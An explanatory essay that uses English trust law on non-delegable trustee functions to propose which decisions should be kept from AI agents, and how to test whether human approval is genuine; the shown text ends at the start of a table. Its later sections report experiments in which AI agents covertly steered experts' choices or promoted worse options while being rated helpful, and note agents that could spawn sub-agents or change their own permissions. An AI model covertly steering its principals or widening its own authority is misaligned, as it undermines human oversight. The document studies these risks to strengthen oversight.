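# Which functions should never be delegated to AI agents: the line drawn by trust law

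## What trustees may delegate and what they must decide themselves

In a trust, one person, the trustee, holds property for the benefit of others. Trustees usually hire people such as brokers, letting agents, solicitors and fund managers to do some of the work, and English law lets them delegate much of it, including decisions that require wide judgement. They may not delegate the decision about who receives the property unless the terms of the trust permit it. They must also keep a few powers over who is in charge of the property.

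An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as paying, buying or running code, with limited step-by-step instruction. Anyone who deploys one must decide, much as a trustee must, what to delegate to it and what to keep for people. Trust law has a long record of attempts to answer this kind of question. English judges have ruled on trustees and their agents since at least 1685, and Parliament set the present line between what trustees may and may not delegate in 2000. Parliament had human agents in mind, so criteria for AI agents that start from that line rest on analogy, not settled law.

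### A family trust

Suppose Ruth dies and leaves a rented flat and £400,000 in savings. Her will gives the flat and the savings to her brother Daniel and her friend Priya as trustees, who must pay the income to Ruth's husband, Martin, for the rest of his life. They may also pay capital to any of Ruth's three grandchildren, in whatever amounts and whenever they think right. When Martin dies, the grandchildren share whatever remains.

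Ruth, who set up the trust, is the settlor. Daniel and Priya are the trustees. Martin and the grandchildren, whom Ruth wanted the trust to benefit, are the beneficiaries. The will, which contains the trust's terms, is the trust instrument. Daniel and Priya legally own the flat and the money, but they can't treat either as their own. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that recommend reforms to English and Scots law, pointed out in *Trustees’ Powers and Duties* (1999) that pension funds, charities and international financial deals also use trusts.

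Soon there is work to do. The flat needs a tenant, the savings need investing, and Tom, the eldest grandchild, asks for £9,000 towards university. If Daniel and Priya bring in help, they become the principal, the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. For an AI agent, the principal is the human or organisation that deploys it. (The word "agent" is looser there. English law does not count software as a person, so an AI system cannot be an agent in the lawyer's sense.)

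Priya is taking advice if she asks an accountant whether the trust can afford Tom's £9,000 and then makes up her mind with Daniel. If the two of them agree to pay and tell the bank to send the money, the bank performs a ministerial act, which means that it carries out a decision someone else has made. The British Columbia Law Institute, a Canadian law reform body, gives everyday examples of ministerial acts in its *Report on Statutory Powers of Delegation by Trustees*, such as cutting a lawn or sending a solicitor to register a land transfer. But if Daniel and Priya tell the accountant to deal with the grandchildren's requests from now on, as she sees fit, they have handed over the decision itself, which is what the law restricts.

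Trustees may take advice, even expert advice on a technical matter, without delegating the decision. According to the *Trustee Act 2000 Explanatory Notes*, trustees who take investment advice but make the decisions themselves need not draw up the written guidance required when they delegate investment. Trustees may also listen to the family. Martin may tell Daniel that Tom is wasting his time at university, and Daniel may agree, provided that he was free to disagree. But a trustee who merely does what Martin wants is acting under dictation, which trustees must not do. The Law Commission's *Trustees’ Powers and Duties*, a 1997 consultation paper with the same title as the later report, says that consultation is fine, and often wise, as long as the trustees alone make the final decision.

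### The maxim and the older line

The traditional rule rests on a Latin maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare* ("a delegate may not delegate"). Ruth chose Daniel and Priya to make a judgement about her grandchildren. If they could pass that judgement to anyone they liked, her choice of trustees would mean little. *Sugden on Powers*, the leading nineteenth-century textbook, stated the rule for every power that requires the holder's own judgement and discretion. Lord Langdale said in 1841 that trustees who manage property for others "have no right to shift their duty on other persons".

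The maxim also applies to company directors and ordinary agents, and the agency cases show its limits better than the trust cases do. The Law Commission drew several exceptions from them, which allow an agent to appoint a sub-agent where any reasonably competent person could do the job equally well, where the task is merely ministerial, where the principal placed no personal confidence in the agent, or where the demands of business require it. In an 1871 case about a burial ground in Rochester, the court held that a sexton could leave grave-digging and bell-ringing to a deputy. One judge contrasted the sexton with a portrait painter, who is hired for his personal skill.

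Trustees, likewise, were never completely banned from delegating. Viscount Radcliffe explained in a 1964 tax case that the law forbids them only from delegating without authority. For a long time the courts supplied some of that authority. In 1754 Lord Hardwicke accepted that trustees could act "by other hands" in cases of legal or moral necessity. Moral necessity turned out to cover whatever prudent people ordinarily did in business, so a trustee could buy stocks through a stockbroker, as other people did. The *Trustee Act 1925* then removed the need to show any necessity, which largely settled when trustees could use agents but not what they could delegate to them.

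Older English law let trustees delegate ministerial acts but not fiduciary discretions, which are choices that trustees must make by their own judgement in the interests of the beneficiaries. These discretions included choosing investments and deciding whether to sell or let land, as well as deciding who gets paid. Daniel and Priya could have sent a broker to buy shares that they had picked, but they could not have let the broker pick the shares. In 1851 a court made trustees pay because they had left the investment of the fund to their solicitor, who misapplied the money.

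The line was easy to state but hard to apply. English judges discussed it only in general terms. American lawyers tried to break it into factors: how much discretion the task involved, the property's nature, value and distance, whether it was capital or income, and whether the task needed professional skill that the trustee did or did not have. They later gave up this approach. Courts also did not always enforce the line. In *Re Muffett* (1887), trustees had turned over the entire management of some eighty rented properties to agents, who found the tenants, collected the rent and ordered the repairs. The Court of Appeal refused the trustees an annuity that the will had given them for their services, but it did not object to the delegation itself.

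Part of the trouble was that nobody was sure what the rule against delegation was for. The American trust scholar John Langbein thought its rationale had "always been murky", and the Law Commission agreed that the usual explanation, the confidence that a settlor places in trustees, was ambiguous. It might mean confidence in particular people, which fits Ruth, who knew Daniel and Priya. But that reading fits badly where a bank is the trustee and the settlor never meets the staff who run the trust, where the original trustee has died and a stranger has taken over, or where someone dies without a will and legal rules select the administrator. The confidence might instead be in the office of trustee, with its high standards of conduct. On that view, the ban exists to keep trustees conscientious and to stop them from escaping liability by handing the work to others.

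If the rule is a means to an end, one can ask whether it works.

### How the line moved

By the 1990s the Law Commission had concluded that it did not, at least for investment and property management. The rule dated from a time when investing was simple and changes of investment were rare. In 1851 a judge told trustees with money to secure for the long term that, without other instructions, they were generally bound to put it into government stock paying three per cent. Trustees in the 1990s faced a huge range of investments, a London market that settled share deals within five days (from 1995) and an electronic system for holding and transferring shares (from 1996). Large funds needed a discretionary fund manager, who buys and sells without asking the client each time, but trustees could not hire one to manage investments in the United Kingdom unless their trust instrument gave them a special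 power to do so.

Trustees got round the problem in unattractive ways. Some went to court for wider powers, which cost nearly £10,000 each time. Some signed individual powers of attorney under a provision that Parliament had meant for something else. Others kept to the letter of the rule by taking professional advice and almost invariably following it, "while going through the motions of giving it due consideration". The Commission endorsed the term "de facto delegation" for this. Some trustees broke the law, and the Commission heard of practitioners who had advised trustees to commit a breach because that was in the best interests of the trust.

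This last point is central to the 1999 report by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission. The part on delegation is the Law Commission's work alone and covers only England and Wales. According to the report, trusteeship increasingly takes professional skills that trustees may not have, but the maxim kept them from giving investment and management decisions to people who did. Rather than making trustees more conscientious, the prohibition could force them to commit breaches of trust if they wanted to run the trust well. The Commission considered some limits on delegation "wholly appropriate" but objected to where the limits fell.

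In 1982 the Law Reform Committee, an earlier official body, had described a clear distinction between administrative and managerial functions, which trustees could properly delegate, and dispositive discretions, which they could not delegate "under any circumstances". A dispositive (or distributive) function involves deciding whether, to whom or in what way benefits are distributed. An administrative function involves managing property or affairs, and may require wide judgement. Although the Committee used almost the same language as the later reform, it declined to let trustees as a body delegate investment decisions, because each trustee could delegate his or her powers individually for a year at a time. In 1997 the Commission answered that markets had changed too much since 1982 for this workaround to be adequate.

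Another option was to draw the line between policy and execution. The Law Commission found this attractive in 1997, with trustees setting the investment policy and professionals carrying it out. The British Columbia Law Institute thought that a distinction between policy and operations would be ideal in theory but was too elusive to use. For example, telling a broker to sell a share once its price falls to a certain level could be investment strategy or day-to-day management, and trustees who hold on to land in a rising market could be making a policy or carrying one out. The Institute preferred the split between administrative and dispositive functions because people could apply it. It was clear that this split was a proposal for what the law should be and did not describe existing law, under which courts had found trustees in breach for delegating purely administrative decisions.

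England also chose this line. It kept the policy idea as a safeguard for administrative functions by requiring trustees to write a policy statement to guide the agent before they delegate asset management. In the consultation, all but one of the respondents who addressed the new line supported its general approach.

Respondents then pointed out a gap in detailed comments. If trustees may delegate every function that is not distributive, they could let an agent choose new trustees, because appointing a trustee gives nobody any money. The Commission thought this was clearly wrong and, without much argument, added an exception for powers to appoint and replace trustees. A plausible reason is that whoever picks the trustees picks the people who will make every later decision about distribution, so delegating the appointment would indirectly delegate those decisions. The exception matters to anyone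 who wants to borrow the line, because even the people who proposed it found that asking "does this decide who gets what?" was not enough.

The Commission's final report also recommended abolishing an exception for property outside the United Kingdom. The 1925 Act let trustees delegate everything for such property, including distribution, and the 1997 paper had proposed keeping this power. One respondent called it a relic of an age of slow communication. Trustees could now reach the other side of the world instantly, so they had no excuse for letting an agent there decide which beneficiaries to pay.

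### The four reserved functions

Parliament enacted the new scheme in section 11 of the *Trustee Act 2000*. Under section 11(2), trustees may authorise an agent to exercise any function except four, which we can call the reserved functions: distribution, deciding whether to charge costs to income or capital, appointing trustees, and further delegation.

Distribution covers any function "relating to whether or in what way" the assets of the trust should go to beneficiaries. This includes deciding whether Tom gets £9,000, £4,000 or nothing, and whether his sister receives the flat itself or money from its sale. The words "relating to" are broad, so it is unclear whether they cover preparatory work. A clerk who adds up Tom's tuition fees decides nothing. But if he ranks the grandchildren's requests and shows the trustees only the top one, he has made a good part of the decision for them, and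 the ranking could fairly be called a function relating to whether assets should go out. The *Trustee Act 2000 Explanatory Notes* paraphrase the provision more loosely, as functions relating to distribution, and do not resolve the point.

Trustees can have an accountant record their costs, but they must decide themselves whether to pay each cost out of income or capital when they are free to use either. Say that a surveyor charges £3,000 for work on Ruth's flat. If the trustees pay the bill from income, Martin has £3,000 less to live on this year. If they pay it from capital, most of the loss falls on the grandchildren, who will one day share a smaller fund. Either choice favours one side of the family at the expense of the other, even though no beneficiary receives a payment. Trustees have a duty to act impartially between beneficiaries with competing interests, and they can breach it through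 an allocation like this without anyone noticing.

A new trustee may be needed if, say, Daniel wants to retire. *Trustee Act 1925, Section 36* allows a replacement to be appointed when a trustee has died, wants to leave, or has stayed out of the United Kingdom for more than twelve months, among other cases. If the will names nobody else to make the appointment, the trustees make it. They can ask a solicitor to suggest candidates and draw up the deed, but they can't have the solicitor choose and appoint someone for them.

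Section 11(2) also bars trustees from giving an agent any power they hold, under the trust instrument or another Act, to delegate their functions or to appoint a nominee or custodian. (Nominees hold trust property in their own name, and custodians keep the assets or documents safe.) If Ruth's will had allowed Daniel and Priya to put the flat under a manager's control, they could have chosen a manager, but they could not have authorised their solicitor to decide which of their functions should go to whom. Without some such rule, people the trustees had never considered could end up exercising the trustees' powers. Trustees may still let an agent appoint a substitute where that is reasonably necessary.

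Trustees may delegate everything else. The limit depends on whether a decision determines how the beneficiaries stand relative to one another, or who will have the power to determine that. The size of the decision has little to do with it. Daniel and Priya may let a fund manager invest all £400,000, even though a bad year could cost the family £80,000, and they may let an agent sell the flat, but they may not let the manager or the agent decide to give Tom £50 for his birthday. Nor is the matter settled by how difficult the decision is or how much judgement it involves, and value, once a factor in American law, no longer is.

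Even on those terms, the line is not perfectly clear, because an administrative function can have a distributive effect. A fund manager who buys shares that pay high dividends favours Martin, who lives off the income, while one who buys shares in young companies that pay none favours the grandchildren. No rewording of section 11(2) would remove that effect. English law leaves the choice of investments with the agent and relies on the trustees to set the balance in advance. The *Trustee Act 2000 Explanatory Notes* give the desired mix of capital growth and income as an example of what a policy statement may contain.

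### How far "non-delegable" goes

These default rules apply where the trust instrument is silent, and a settlor may widen or narrow them. Charities have a separate list, and pension trusts have special rules.

Even without special wording in the will, "never" would be too strong. *Trustee Act 1925, Section 25* lets an individual trustee delegate all of their trusts, powers and discretions, including decisions about distribution, by power of attorney, a formal document that authorises one person to act for another. So if Priya takes a job abroad for six months, someone else can vote on Tom's fees in her place. Under the *Trustee Delegation Act 1999*, the arrangement lasts for twelve months at most, and Priya is liable for whatever her stand-in does as though she had done it herself. The arrangement is closer to temporarily replacing a person than to handing over a task, and Parliament provided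 it for that purpose.

A breach of section 11(2) doesn't undo the agent's appointment either. Suppose Daniel and Priya do tell their accountant to choose among the grandchildren. Under section 24 of the *Trustee Act 2000*, the authorisation is still valid, so that outsiders who deal with the accountant need not check whether the trustees stayed within their powers. As the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission explained in their notes to the draft Bill, the trustees must make good any loss to the trust, and the accountant may also be liable for meddling in a trustee's work. "Non-delegable" thus means that trustees do wrong if they delegate, even though the delegation takes effect.

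Lawyers also use "non-delegable" in a different sense in tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs such as negligence. The leading English authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson in Basildon and suffered a serious brain injury. An independent contractor had supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard, who did not work for the education authority. Ordinarily, one is not liable for the negligence of an independent contractor, but the girl's lawyers argued that the authority owed her a "non-delegable duty of care". Lord Sumption explained that where someone has taken a vulnerable person into their care, the law may require them not just to be careful but to ensure that whoever does the work is careful too. The work itself "may well be delegable, and usually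 is", but whoever took the person into their care remains legally responsible.

Courts are still extending this kind of liability. In the High Court of Australia's *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026), a man sued over a priest's sexual abuse of him in 1969, when he was thirteen. The court held that a delegate's intentional crime can put the holder of a non-delegable duty in breach. This overturned long-standing precedent, as the law firm Clyde & Co explains in *A New Frontier for Institutional Liability* (2026). The case does not concern section 11 or what a trustee may ask an agent to decide, although the defendants have "Trustees" in their name.

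In practice, one sense can apply without the other. An education authority may hire outside swimming teachers and leave every decision in the water to them, but it is still liable if they are negligent. Daniel and Priya may hire a fund manager, and they are not liable for the manager's mistakes if they chose and supervised the manager with proper care. But offering to cover any loss would not entitle the trustees to let the accountant decide about Tom's £9,000. By analogy, a company's promise to compensate anyone its AI agent harms settles who pays, but not whether the company should have let the agent make the decision at all.

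## Trustees who signed without deciding: Turner v Turner and human approval of AI proposals

Trustees can formally hold the power to decide without ever using it themselves, as happened in *Turner v Turner*, a 1983 English High Court case. A farmer had set up a discretionary trust, in which the trustees choose which beneficiaries receive property and how much. Neither he nor the family friends he appointed as trustees understood it.

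According to Studer's *Modern trustee decision-making* (2016), the friends thought that their only job was to do as the farmer asked, and that they would have to look after the family's interests only if something happened to him or his wife. Until then, reading the documents they signed would have felt like prying into his private affairs. So for years they signed whatever the solicitors put in front of them, including three deeds of appointment, which gave trust property to particular beneficiaries.

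Mervyn Davies J set the appointments aside, although the trustees had the power to make them and their signatures were genuine. The trustees had not known that they had any discretion while the farmer was alive, had not understood the deeds, and had decided nothing before signing. "They merely signed when requested," the judge said. Because they had never applied their minds to the matter, they had not exercised the power at all, and the appointments had no legal effect.

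A rule against delegation would not clearly have applied to the trustees in Turner v Turner, because they had authorised nobody to decide in their place. The same problem arises when an organisation reserves a decision for people but lets an AI agent prepare it, since a person can approve the proposal without deciding anything. The organisation therefore needs a further standard, which we can call the genuine-decision requirement: a decision has been kept for people only if the person who made it knew there was a choice and considered it. This requirement is an extrapolation from trust law, not a legal duty on those who deploy AI agents.

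### What trustees must do before they decide

The duty of consideration applies only to fiduciary powers, which people hold for someone else's benefit. Trustees with such a power must know that they have it and consider from time to time whether to use it. Studer cites a 1947 Australian case in which an executor had the power to give a company more time to repay a debt. The executor let the debt run until the company went into liquidation, and the estate lost the whole amount. The court would not excuse the loss, because the executor had to make an active choice about using the power and had instead been careless.

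Trustees must also find out what they need to know. They should have a broad idea of how many beneficiaries there are and who they are, and they may need to take professional advice. In *Abacus v Barr* (2003), a settlor wanted the trustee to set aside 40 per cent of the fund for his two sons. The trustee's representative, who had no power to decide anything himself, misunderstood and reported 60 per cent, so the trustee appointed 60 per cent. The court held that the trustee had failed in its duty to find out what the settlor really wanted.

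Trustees must also weigh relevant considerations and ignore irrelevant ones. One judge's example of a capricious decision was choosing a beneficiary by height or complexion. In a 1918 case, a mother refused to use a power in her daughter's favour because the daughter had married without her consent. Studer thinks such prejudice may amount to refusing to consider the matter at all.

Trustees must reach their own view, however seriously they take the settlor's wishes or an expert's advice. Lay trustees who receive an actuary's advice on a pension surplus must assess that advice as best they can, even though they could not have produced it. In 2015, a Jersey court applied a similar standard to the appointment of a trustee, which is one of the reserved functions in English law. The person with the power of appointment had approved a New Zealand trust company without considering its expertise,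 experience or finances. The court struck down the appointment as irrational.

### How Pitt v Holt limits the duty

If courts applied these steps strictly, almost any decision that turned out badly would be open to challenge, since trustees nearly always overlook some fact. English courts for a time let trustees undo costly mistakes on this basis, but the UK Supreme Court restricted the practice in *Pitt v Holt* (2013).

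Lord Walker distinguished acts outside trustees' powers, which are void and have no legal effect, from decisions within their powers that trustees reach after deliberating badly. Those trustees have still made a decision, and it is "voidable", meaning that it stands unless a court sets it aside. A court may do that only if the failure was serious enough to be a breach of fiduciary duty. Trustees need not have considered every relevant matter, and they do not normally commit a breach by relying on apparently competent professional advice that turns out to be wrong. Earlier, as a more junior judge, Lord Walker had warned that too strict a test could put intolerable burdens on trustees, who often work unpaid.

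This sets a low standard for people who approve AI proposals. They can be hurried, partly informed and even wrong, as long as they actually make a decision. The trustees in *Turner v Turner* failed even this standard because they had not deliberated at all. Lord Walker thought anyone familiar with trusts would find their situation hard to imagine, although he added that some offshore trustees may come close to treating obedience to the settlor as their main duty.

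### When advice has already settled the matter

Someone who clicks "approve" usually knows that they could click "reject", so they are better placed than the farmer's friends. But a proposal contains many smaller choices, such as what to count, which period to look at and whom to leave out. If the agent made these choices and the approver sees only the result, the approver may not know that there was anything to choose. Trustees must also reconsider a power from time to time, so clicking "always allow" for reserved decisions is better described as delegation than approval.

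*Towards Selection as Power* (2026), by De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz of the Spanish bank Santander, calls the ability to shape the options "selection power". An agent can fail to generate an option, generate it but not show it, or present it unattractively. The human then chooses freely from what is left. The paper argues that for high-stakes, irreversible decisions, selection power is often a bigger risk than poor reasoning by the agent.

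Suppose forty employees apply to a company hardship fund that can make eight grants, and an agent shows the trustees the ten strongest applications. The trustees still choose among the ten, but the agent has turned down the other thirty. Whether that matters depends on who set the test. If the trustees had decided to exclude anyone earning above £25,000 and the agent applied that rule, its work was ministerial. If the agent decided what "strongest" meant, it made thirty dispositive decisions that no trustee considered.

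A recommendation that still shows the trustees all forty applications is closer to ordinary advice, but it may still decide the outcome if nobody looks beyond it. One check is to ask the approvers what else they could have done and why they didn't do it. Given *Pitt v Holt*, they don't need a complete answer, but a trustee who can only repeat the agent's reasons may not have considered the alternatives.

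De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz would take some of this power away from the agent. In their design, a mechanism outside the agent's control generates the options, and doing nothing is always one of them. They tested it in simulated financial scenarios and found that it stopped the agent from determining the outcome, although some options still came up more often than others.

### How often people follow an agent

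Formal human authorisation may not guarantee a human decision, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The report cites a trial by Anthropic's researchers in which people chose the option that their agent had covertly been told to favour 86% of the time. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) says that experts who work with an agent usually assume "they still make the decisions that matter", and the trial has become the standard evidence against that assumption.

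The figure comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates cause and effect, to analyse data on whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or discontinue an advice service for farms. Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had to make four choices on which competent analysts could differ. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), a Chinese account of the trial, lists them: how to measure productivity, which statistical method to use, whether to cover all members or only those enrolled, and whether large farms should count for more.

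For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, but participants did not know this. The agent made an honest case for its side and had instructions to switch sides if the data clearly pointed the other way. Participants who ignored the agent would have matched its preference about half the time, so the baseline is 50%. An option was 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

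The 86% covers only these four choices. Participants also decided whether to recommend expanding the service or ending it, a decision much closer to the approvals that concern Apollo. The agent's preference shifted that recommendation by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). That result doesn't rule out influence. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the agent's assigned preferences, against 61% by always guessing the more common answer. The agent seems to have influenced the recommendation mainly through the earlier choices.

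Some participants may have been convinced by the agent's argument rather than rubber-stamping its proposal, and a trustee who is persuaded by honest advice has still made a decision. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that participants who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. In 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Those decisions come closest to failing the genuine-decision requirement, and their share is much smaller than 86%.

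Participants' own accounts of how they decided were unreliable. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Approvers are therefore likely to say they made up their own minds, so an organisation learns little by asking them.

The trial was limited because it used one task with synthetic data, the participants were new to farming, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 people had started. The researchers had also told the agent which options to prefer. But agents can have preferences without such instructions. In a check with no assigned preference, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

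Working with the agent also made the analyses better. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The group without AI had only eleven people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Such a gain is a good reason to delegate administrative work, but it would not justify delegating a reserved decision.

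Other experiments suggest that an agent's influence depends on the decision. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises one in which 233 people took advice on money or personal problems. Some of the AI advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. These advisers raised the share of people who preferred a worse option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios, and most participants still called them helpful. But *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when real money was at stake. Its 572 participants included decision-makers who chose how to split £97 between themselves and a malaria charity if they won a lottery. People probably have firmer views about giving away their own money than about which statistical method to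 use. If so, approvers with no prior view of the case are the most likely to follow the agent.

### Permission prompts

Many coding agents ask before they run a command or change a file, so they provide data on how people approve AI proposals in everyday use. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported at the time that, by Anthropic's figures, users approved 93% of prompts. By August it was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

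An approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people review commands, because if 97 in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive person will approve 97. A better measure is how many harmful commands get through. The software company Hyrax reports that in a test by Anthropic, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used the comparison to justify making automated review the default, so it had a stake in the result.

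People did better in a browser game that the software developer Wauters built to test them (*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, 2026). Across 409,000 decisions made under time pressure, the average player missed one threat in three, and 7% of players approved everything. But about 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew they were being tested. Threats at work are rare and come without warning, so the game probably overstates how well people review commands there.

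Under the line drawn by trust law, a classifier may screen commands, because running code safely is an administrative function. It makes sense to use a classifier if it does this better than a tired person. A classifier could also check a reserved decision for errors, but it could not supply the judgement that the human is supposed to exercise.

People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks for approval less often and about larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans but about 3% of individual prompts. Part of the difference may be that plans are more often wrong, or more a matter of taste. Closer attention can also reduce how much people finish. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a study of 20 professionals who did the same data-science assignment with an agent. Those who delegated more finished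 more of it but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, and they got less done.

### Testing approvers with seeded flaws

Pistillo and colleagues propose testing whether human approval is a real check by slipping deliberately flawed proposals in among the real ones and counting how many the humans override. Their proposal concerns AI companies' own decisions, but the method would suit any approver, including doctors who sign off on insurers' refusals. The US Transportation Security Administration already tests airport staff in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray screens, and American clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results they do not know.

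At the hardship fund, an agent reads each application and proposes an award, and a trustee called Elena approves or rejects it. She has eight hours a month for this and receives 240 proposals, which gives her two minutes for each. Reading one file properly takes ten minutes, so she would need forty hours to read them all.

A colleague has planted 20 flawed proposals among the 240. Some leave out an important fact that is in the file, such as a disabled child. Some misreport an amount, as the representative did in *Abacus v Barr*, and others refuse someone who plainly qualifies. Elena knows that the fund runs such tests, but not which proposals were planted. The system blocks payment on them.

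She rejects 6 of the 20 planted proposals and 4 of the 220 real ones. Her overall approval rate of 96% could be that of a careful trustee with a good agent, but her 30% override rate on the planted flaws is too low for a careful trustee. With only 20 planted cases, her true override rate could plausibly be anywhere between 12% and 54%. If 11 of the real proposals have similar flaws, then at a 30% rate she would catch about three and approve about eight.

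The trustees could reduce the number of decisions that need Elena's judgement, since she is 32 hours short and telling her to concentrate won't fix that. They might adopt a fixed rule that anyone earning under £25,000 gets up to £300 towards an emergency repair, with the amount set by the bill. If 180 of the 220 real applications fall under the rule, the agent can pay those, because the trustees have already decided them. Someone should still check a sample. That leaves Elena 40 applications plus 8 planted ones, which take eight hours at ten minutes each.

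After five months the trustee will have seen 40 planted proposals. If she overrides 34 of them, her override rate is 85%, with a plausible range of roughly 70% to 94%. The colleague must also count how many sound proposals the trustee rejects, since rejecting everything would score 100%. In Wauters's game, 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

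Trust law sets no pass mark, and *Pitt v Holt* is a reason not to demand perfection. The fund could compare Elena's score with how well she spots the same kinds of problem in files that come without a proposal. If she does much worse when the agent has proposed an answer, the approval step is weakening her judgement. Her real performance may also be lower than her score, because people behave differently when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues point out.

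Seeded flaws test whether Elena notices mistakes, but not whether she makes the discretionary choices herself, such as between £300 and £600 when both might be reasonable. To test that, the fund could use the design of the Anthropic trial. It would give her fictional files, so that no real applicant's award depended on chance, and randomly vary which of the two amounts the agent recommends. If her awards match the recommendation about half the time, it has little effect on her, but if they nearly always match, it determines most of her awards, however carefully she reads the files. In that case, she could write down her own figure before seeing the agent's, and the fund could repeat the test to see whether that helps.

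## Criteria for what to keep from an AI agent

Before a fund can test whether Elena really decides, it must work out which decisions to give her. The four reserved functions are a starting point, but they are a good guide to AI agents only if the reasons for reserving them also apply to AI.

Those reasons are hard to find in the official papers. In its 1999 report, the Law Commission hardly argued for keeping distribution with trustees, and its notes on the draft Bill give no reason for reserving the choice between income and capital. Anyone who wants to extend the line to AI therefore has to reconstruct the reasons, and others might reconstruct them differently.

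### Why trustees keep these functions

The traditional explanation, the settlor's personal confidence in the trustees, can't explain where the line falls. Ruth may have chosen Daniel because he is good with money, yet the law lets him hand the savings to a fund manager. Daniel and Priya still may not pass on their power as they please, for the narrower reason that Ruth gave it to them to use for other people. That reason also applies to anyone who deploys an AI agent to use a power held for others, no matter why they came to hold it.

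A better explanation of the line is that nobody can check a distribution against an outside standard. If a fund manager loses money, the trustees can compare the results with those of similar funds. If an agent sells a flat too cheaply, a valuer can work out what it was worth. No such comparison can settle whether a beneficiary should have had £9,000, £4,000 or nothing.

Courts do little to correct a bad distribution. The Law Commission cites *Gisborne v Gisborne* (1877) for the general rule that courts will not overrule trustees who act in good faith, even if the judges think the trustees unwise. The Court of Appeal later held that trustees must ask themselves the right questions, read the trust deed correctly and avoid conclusions that no reasonable trustees could reach, which still leaves them wide discretion. According to *Delegation of Trustees' Powers and Current Developments in Investment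 Funds Management*, an Australian article, the trustee's subjective judgement largely determines what serves the beneficiaries' interests. The duty of care in the 2000 Act does not help either, because the Commission deliberately did not apply it to the decision whether to use a discretion.

Suppose Daniel and Priya could lawfully let their accountant decide the grandchildren's requests. If the accountant honestly but foolishly gave Tom most of the fund, the other two grandchildren would probably have no remedy. Since later review is unlikely to correct a bad decision, the law has to protect the grandchildren by controlling who decides.

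The history of property valuation supports this explanation. In cases from 1880 and 1907, English judges held that trustees committed a breach of trust if they agreed to sell at a price someone else would fix. Valuers then worked largely by impression, so the choice of valuer mattered a good deal. By 1997 valuers did the same task using well-understood principles, so others could check their answers. The Law Commission doubted that the old cases were still good law, partly because trustees who sent the question to a valuer were no longer delegating a discretion.

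The lack of a standard matters at least as much with AI agents. An organisation can log everything an agent reads and rerun it on the same file with one detail changed, which it can't do with an accountant. It can then find out whether the agent misread a form or treated identical applicants differently, but not whether the agent was right to put school fees before rent.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, prove a related result about monitoring. If two runs of a system leave identical records, but the system kept to its goal in only one of them, a monitor that reads only the records can't judge both runs correctly. It needs outside information. Their example is a reference in a scientific paper, which looks the same whether or not the cited work exists, so the checker has to search the literature. For Tom's £9,000, the missing information is the judgement of the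 people Ruth chose, which can't be looked up.

Accountability is another possible reason. Trustees may have to repay the trust for their mistakes, and the beneficiaries know whom to ask for an explanation. An AI agent has no money, so responsibility falls on whoever deployed it. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger to claim a discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But accountability doesn't explain why trustees may delegate investment but not distribution, since they also answer for how they choose and supervise a fund manager. It is a better argument for the genuine-decision requirement, because people who must answer for a decision should know why they made it.

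Another danger is that an agent will extend its own authority. If the accountant could appoint trustees, she could choose people who would let her do as she liked. The Law Commission thought delegation significantly riskier where agents could sub-delegate, limit their own liability or act despite a conflict of interest, and it recommended allowing such terms only where they were reasonably necessary. The danger is greater with AI agents because a software agent with the right access can start another agent or change its own permissions in seconds, whereas a fund manager has to find and hire a sub-agent.

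### The criteria

These reasons suggest a set of criteria for AI agents, though only by analogy.

The first step in applying the criteria is to establish for whom the principal holds the power and whether whoever conferred it allowed the principal to delegate it. A man who lets an agent spend his own money on birthday presents holds the power for himself, so he can delegate all of it, including the choice of who gets a present. Daniel and Priya hold theirs for Ruth's family. If Ruth's will had let them delegate awards, the criteria would not prevent it, although a clause written with accountants in mind might not cover software. Lawyers dispute whether a settlor could make an AI the trustee. In an organisation, the power may come from a statute, a contract or a charity's constitution.

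If the principal holds the power for others and has no permission to pass it on, four tests apply, one for each reserved function.

| Test | Question | A decision to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss | Does the decision settle whether, or in what way, any of the people for whom the principal holds the power gain or lose? | Which applicants get a hardship grant |
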